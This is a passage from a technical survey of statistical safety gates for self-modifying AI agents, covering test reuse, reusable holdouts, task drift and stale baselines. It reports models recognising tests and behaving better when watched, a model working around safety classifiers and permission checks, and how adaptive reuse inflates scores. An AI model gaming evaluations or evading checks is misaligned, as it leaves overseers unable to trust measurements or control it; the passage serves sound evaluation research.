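where β is less than 1 and C depends on the overlap. When δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, it is possible to choose β so that these limits have a finite sum. The expected number of accepted changes is then finite too. Wu and colleagues' similar result required a fixed limit on how strongly any single result could favour the candidate. Scrivens allows extreme results as long as they are rare enough.

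This theorem may not apply to schedules that shrink more slowly, like the one in SEA's gate, but they still allow very few acceptances over any realistic number of steps. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes are normally distributed and one standard deviation apart. If one false acceptance is expected across a million proposals, the best possible classifier accepts only about 87 safe changes.

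As with Wu and colleagues' result, larger samples offer a way out, because the theorem assumes that the overlap stays the same.

Scrivens also proposes proving that changes are safe. If a change of size r in the parameters can alter the system's behaviour by at most L × r, and the system is a distance m from unsafe behaviour, then every change smaller than m/L is safe. For 147,456 adjustable parameters in the language model GPT-2, this check accepted 35% of safe changes, but it relied on an estimate of L. Scrivens had proven values of L only for up to 17,408 parameters.

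*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the companion paper, acknowledges that the safety margin can shrink towards zero over successive changes if optimization keeps pushing towards the boundary. The proofs remain valid, but the changes they permit become smaller and smaller.

### How developers test new models

AI developers do not run fully self-certifying chains, because people decide whether to release a model. But they do use existing models to test new ones. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic had earlier used a version of the previous frontier model as investigator and judge, to avoid having a model grade itself. For Mythos Preview, both the previous model and the new one served in these roles, and the two sets of scores followed similar trends.

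A related check measured favouritism towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. According to *Section 4b*, from the same summary, the bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for the newest models and larger for some earlier ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.2 points is equivalent to 0.02, the tolerance in many of the earlier examples. The bias would largely cancel out when comparing two Claude models, but not when comparing a Claude model with another developer's.

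A candidate may also help maintain its own test. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes how Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurements this way, but found no evidence of dangerous behaviour. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic also considered whether a model used heavily within the company could alter the results of safety research.

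These assessments also depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Claude Mythos 5. Monitoring during internal use also caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, so faults may also be found outside pre-release testing.

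The timing of the tests matters because a model can act inside the company before its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

### When a successor recognizes the test

Even an outside tester may get a misleading result if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose the original misbehaves in 10% of cases, both in tests and in ordinary use. A later generation also misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases, but it recognizes half of the tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate is 5%, so it appears to have improved on the original when it has not. If it misbehaved in 18% of ordinary cases, its measured rate would be 9%, still slightly better than the original's. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

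Developers have found that several generations of models can recognize tests. In 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that this model showed signs of recognizing tests about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always express this awareness, so counting explicit remarks underestimates it. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

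OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models may recognize when they are being evaluated. Training data can contribute to the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites experiments in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

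Researchers can estimate part of the effect of test recognition by suppressing the model's internal signals associated with it. Transformer reported that when Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. The model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so test recognition explained only part of its measured improvement.

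## Reused tests, changed tasks and an ageing reference

Even if the tester is reliable and the successor does not recognize the test, a certificate can be no more reliable than its data. The calculations so far assumed that test tasks are fresh and drawn from the same distribution as the tasks the agent will meet. Both assumptions are hard to maintain over a long chain. Most developers reuse test tasks because good ones are expensive, and the agent's work changes.

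### How reuse inflates scores

A test's failure probability δ holds only if the sampled tasks did not influence the successor. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and a proposer generates 100 rules that answer at random. If it keeps the rule that scores highest on the test, that rule will score about 54% there and 50% on new questions.

The proposer can score much higher on the test by combining the rules. It reverses every rule that scored below half, so that all of them score slightly above half, and takes a majority vote. The vote is right on about 60% of the test questions but only 50% of new ones. With 1,000 rules, it is right on about 79% of the test questions. For k rules and n questions, with k much smaller than n, the vote's accuracy on the test exceeds its true accuracy by roughly √(k/n)/π. The proposer needs only one bit of feedback per rule, so hiding the exact scores does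 not prevent this.

A small inflation in the measured score is enough to invalidate a certificate. Under the simple gate with a tolerance and half-width of 0.02, a successor that is 0.02 worse than its reference passes at most 1% of the time. If reuse raises its measured score by 0.02, it appears equal to the reference and passes about half the time. Drawing a larger sample from the same tasks doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the inflated score more precise.

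Reusing tests distorts comparisons with the original agent more than comparisons with the parent. Suppose each generation gains 0.002 more on the test tasks than on other tasks. Comparing an agent with its parent then overstates the improvement by only 0.002, because the parent's score is inflated by nearly as much. The original's score is not inflated, so by generation 50 a comparison with it overstates the improvement by 0.10.

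### The reusable holdout

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how to reuse a test set safely. The method places a filter between the analyst and the holdout set, a sample reserved for checking results found on separate training data. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a candidate's accuracy, the filter calculates it on both sets. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the filter returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with random noise and counts the query toward a fixed limit.

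The noise ensures that no single holdout item has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy. This makes it hard for the analyst to learn the sample's quirks. The number of questions the filter can answer accurately may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them lead to a disagreement. A proposer that keeps overfitting to its training data will use up the budget.

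### How large the effect is in practice

The size of the effect depends mainly on how many test items there are and how often the agent uses them. In Hu and Tang's prompt-rewriting loops, the final test score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

Wu and colleagues' image classifier showed little score inflation with a much larger development set. They selected candidates on 13,769 development images and later scored them on 12,804 images not used for training or selection. The first candidate gained 11.69 points on the development images and 11.99 on the unused ones. The second candidate's small gain almost disappeared on the unused images. But the run had only two rounds of three candidates each, so it provides little evidence about long chains.

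In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) test RiseHarness, a system that modifies language-model agents by rewriting the software around a fixed model. It used the same 100 hard command-line tasks to find failures and to choose between versions. They then ran the final versions on 89 tasks from a second benchmark that had not influenced the changes.

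| Model | Gain on reused tasks | Gain on second benchmark | Share of failures removed, reused tasks | Share of failures removed, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 5.25 points | 3.09 points | 10.6% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.25 points | 3.09 points | 16.8% | 11.1% |

Both models gained less on the second benchmark. Reuse may have inflated their gains on the first, but they also started from higher scores on the second, which left less room to improve. GPT-6-sol reduced its failures by a larger share on the second benchmark than on the first, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reduced its failures by a smaller share. These results therefore don't show how much of the difference in gains is due to reuse.

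The paper's main comparison lists a larger gain of 7.30 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the second benchmark. That figure comes from an earlier version, labelled in the paper as the best observed on that benchmark. Choosing a version by its score on the second benchmark makes that benchmark part of the selection, so the 7.30 may itself be inflated.

### TRUST's allowance for reused tasks

Gao and colleagues designed TRUST, their gate for limiting the share of bad updates, to allow for reused tasks. Each round draws up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200 and then returns them. If every round uses all 40, the expected share of the pool already used is 20% before round 2, 67% before round 6 and 89% before round 11.

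TRUST rescales each score difference D to Y = (1 + D)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. A successor exactly at the tolerance ε has an average Y of (1 − ε)/2. Before each draw, the gate calculates ζ, the probability that the next task is one it has used before, and raises the average that a successor has to beat to

(1 − ε)/2 + ζβ.

The constant β sets the strength of the correction. In the main experiments, ε was 0.10 and β was 0.01, so the threshold rose from 0.45 to at most 0.46. In terms of the original score difference, it rose from −0.10 to at most −0.08, so the correction allows for up to two percentage points of inflation on reused tasks.

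The guarantee assumes a limit on this inflation. For any successor whose true loss is at least ε, the average Y on a reused task must be no more than β above (1 − ε)/2, whatever happened earlier. Gao and colleagues do not derive β from data, and they explain that the right value depends on how the proposer uses feedback from earlier tests. Failed cases and summaries of common errors give the proposer different information about the pool, so they may inflate Y by different amounts.

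Judging by Hu and Tang's loops, an allowance of two points may be too small for a pool of 200 tasks, though their procedure was different. When every task is reused, the largest permitted β raises the threshold to 1, which no score can exceed, so reused tasks then provide no evidence in a successor's favour. In one of the six TRUST combinations, the share of accepted updates that failed to improve fell from 23% without the correction to zero at β = 0.03, but this comparison used only five runs per setting.

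### Fresh draws from a fixed pool

Wu and colleagues avoid an assumption about inflation by certifying only the average score on one fixed pool of images.

1. The tester freezes the successor and its reference. The score difference on every item in the pool is now a fixed number, even where nobody has calculated it.
2. The tester draws items at random with replacement, independently of everything that happened before. Each draw has an expected difference equal to the pool's average difference.
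3. The draws are independent given the history, so the usual tests keep their stated failure probability for the pool's average.

It doesn't matter if the proposer already has the results on some items, because it cannot predict which items the tester will draw next. In the experiment, each test drew 25,000 times from 49,968 images and covered about 19,600 different ones. By chance, about 7,700 images would have appeared in both tests.

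The argument fails if the agent chooses its successor after seeing the draws, if the tester counts an old sample again instead of drawing a new one, or if the model or scoring rule changes during the test.

This certificate does not extend to new tasks. An agent that memorized the whole pool would have a perfect true score on it, and testing the agent on every item would remove the sampling error without showing how it performs on new tasks. If the pool had not influenced a successor, Hoeffding's inequality would put the successor's pool average within 0.014 of its true average, with a failure probability of 0.01 for each direction. Once feedback from the pool has shaped the successor, no such limit holds without further assumptions.

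Keeping some tasks unused is simpler. A reserve of 230,000 tasks is enough for ten tests of 23,000 pairs each, and after each test the proposer can use its tasks for development. Reuse most distorts comparisons with the original, so those comparisons should get the reserved tasks first.

### When the task distribution moves

Fresh tasks can still be the wrong ones if the agent's work has changed since the test. Theorem 10 of *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a guarantee for this case. Let ηₖ be the total variation distance between the task distributions at steps k and k + 1. If the failure probabilities of all steps add up to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β,

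(final agent's score on the final tasks) − (original's score on the first tasks) ≥ sum of guaranteed gains − sum of all ηₖ.

The proof splits each step in two. First the agent changes while the tasks stay the same, and the certificate guarantees the gain. Then the tasks change while the agent stays the same, which can lower the average score by at most ηₖ because scores lie between 0 and 1. Adding up all the steps gives the result.

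The guarantee grows only when the agent adopts a change, but drift reduces it at every step. Suppose an agent runs 40 tests and adopts ten changes, each with a guaranteed gain of 0.03. If the tasks shift by 0.005 per step, the overall guarantee is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If they shift by 0.01, it is −0.10, and the agent may be doing worse than when it started.

Comparing the two agents on today's tasks through this chain of certificates is even harder, because the drift may have helped the original and hurt the successor. The total drift therefore has to be subtracted twice. At 0.005 per step, the guaranteed lead over the original is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. Testing both agents directly on fresh tasks from today's distribution avoids both deductions.

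However, the direct test does not show whether performance has held up over time. If the original scored 0.80 on the old tasks but scores 0.50 on today's, a successor that scores 0.55 passes easily, although users now get much worse results than at the start. The test result also becomes outdated as the tasks change. If they shift by 0.01 after the test, the original's average can rise by 0.01 while the successor's falls by 0.01, so a permitted loss of 0.02 can grow to 0.04.

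Measuring drift precisely takes a lot of data. The harness theory proposes sorting tasks into categories and comparing how often each category occurs in each distribution. With 100 categories, 10,000 tasks from each distribution and a failure probability of 0.01, its bound on the measurement error is 0.13. Reducing the bound to 0.02 takes about 440,000 tasks from each distribution. The method also requires each agent to perform about equally well on all the tasks within a category.

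An update can change the tasks an agent is given. If a coding agent gets better at large projects, users may bring it more of them, and its average success rate may fall even though it has improved on every task. This shift happens after the update is adopted, so a test before adoption can't measure it. To guarantee performance after the shift, the agent needs to know in advance the most that the shift could lower performance, and must subtract that amount from the guaranteed gain.

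Past results can also become a poor guide to which agent is better, as they did in Feng and colleagues' simulations with time trends.

### When the right answers change

When the rules change, good successors can fail an old test. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated compliance checks in a lending business, using simple programs in place of language models. Partway through each run, the regulator reinterpreted a rule, for example by raising the ownership threshold for a flag from 25% to 40%. The existing agent then flagged too many cases.

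A gate that judged candidates by the old labels rejected all of them, because a correct adaptation looked like a loss of accuracy. Another version relabelled the stored cases under the new rule before testing. Over 90 runs, this gate accepted 144 of 7,449 candidate changes, and none of those accepted increased errors on cases withheld from the gate.

Relabelling requires someone to write the new rule as a program, and Akhtyamov warns that the agent would also adapt faithfully to a mistaken rule. The original agent is a poor standard with either set of labels. It is almost always right under the old labels, so the test favours agents that keep following the old rule. Its mistakes under the new labels allow less accurate agents to pass.

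### Tasks the original could not attempt

The original is also a weak baseline for tasks it could not do. If generation 0 could not browse the web, it scores zero on tasks that require browsing, and no successor can score lower.

Mixing these tasks with older ones weakens the whole test. Suppose half of today's tasks are new, and the original scores 0.80 on the old ones and zero on the new ones, an average of 0.40. Generation 30 scores 0.90 on both. If its successor scores 0.40 on both, it matches the original's average and passes, even though it scores half as high as the original on old tasks and less than half as high as its parent on new ones.

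Separate certificates for old and new tasks solve this. The agent can compare its performance on old tasks with generation 0's, and its performance on new tasks with that of the first generation that proved it could do them. With a total failure probability of 0.01 across the two groups and a tolerance of 0.02, each group needs about 26,500 pairs.

A restraint defined relative to the original agent can instead become too strict when later agents gain new tools. An original without access to email never sent a harmful message because it could not send any. A limit on probability ratios relative to that original would forbid all use of email, since any action the original never takes has an infinite ratio. People therefore have to decide what counts as mild use of a new tool, because the original's behaviour includes no examples of using it.

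### Stored scores and fresh runs

Reusing the original agent's old scores avoids running it again, which would take as many resources as running the successor. But those scores may no longer hold, because an agent's results also depend on things outside its code. Akhtyamov points out that the same software can behave differently when a provider updates the underlying model, a tool returns different data or the contents of a search index change.

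Suppose the original once scored 0.70, and a model update has since raised every agent's score by 0.05. A successor that scores 0.71 today is 0.04 worse than the original, which would now score 0.75, but it looks slightly better when compared with the stored score. If a search service had become less reliable instead, comparisons with stored scores would make good successors look bad.

Reusing a stored score also carries the measurement error from one run into every later test. If the original scored 0.01 too low by chance in its recorded run, every later successor faces a bar that is 0.01 too low. Rerunning the original for each test gives each test its own measurement error.

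Wang, Shi and colleagues collect new runs of every candidate but keep the current version's reference data after a rejection. These records help find recurring failures, but they would become a less reliable baseline if many candidates were rejected in a row while outside services changed.

Rerunning the original agent works only while it still runs properly. If a tool it depends on has changed its interface, the original may score near zero, and almost any successor will pass. Repairing the connection fixes this, but the repaired copy is not quite the original. Fixed model versions and recorded tool responses can preserve the old conditions, and regular checks on a fixed set of prompts can reveal when something has changed. But a test under old conditions does not measure how the agents compare when they use today's tools.

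### Growth in what successors can represent

Successors may also become more complex than the original. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider the set of all prediction rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself. They show that the agent is guaranteed to learn from data, whatever its distribution, if and only if this set has a bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the rules in a set can label in every possible way.

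For instance, an agent might sort points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 99 can produce any labelling of 100 points, so a perfect fit to 100 examples is no evidence of a real pattern. If the agent keeps raising the degree whenever that improves the fit, no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution. Limiting each generation's collection of polynomials separately does not help, since small collections can combine into an unbounded one.

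This result concerns whether the agent can find a good rule, not whether it can test one it has already found. Once the agent freezes its successor, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average score difference between two fixed agents, and the number of other successors it could have built does not affect the bound. For example, a polynomial that fits 100 random labels perfectly is right about half the time on fresh examples, and an ordinary test will reveal this. An agent whose complexity grows without limit may stop finding real improvements, but fresh tests keep their stated failure probability.

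Capacity matters again if the agent reuses its test tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin allow reuse if the collection of possible rules, its capacity limit and the acceptance thresholds are all fixed before anyone sees the test data. The test set then has to be large enough to be accurate for every rule in the collection at once. For M possible successors compared with generation 0, the union bound gives

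n = 2(ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε².

If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any possible successor, M is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the test set needs about 3.5 million tasks. This set would cover every generation, whereas fresh tests with the same total failure probability would use that many tasks in about 80 generations. For successors that take a million bits to specify, which is still small for a neural network, the reused set would need about 3.5 billion tasks.

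The table compares how these problems affect the two references when the question is how the current agent compares with generation 0.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Which reference suffers more |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks did not influence the successor | Repeated feedback from the same tasks | The original, because inflation from the whole chain counts |
| The tester draws tasks after the successor is fixed | Choosing a successor after seeing the draws, or recounting an old sample | Both equally |
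| The test tasks match today's work | Drift, or users responding to an update | The parent, because the drift between tests adds up |
| The scoring labels are still right | A change in the rules | The original, if it follows the old rule |
| The reference can attempt the tasks | New tools and new kinds of work | The original |
| Both agents run under the same conditions | Stored scores, updated models or broken tools | The original, because its scores and software are older |
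| The collection of possible successors has limited capacity | Unlimited growth in complexity | Neither with fresh tasks; both with reused ones |
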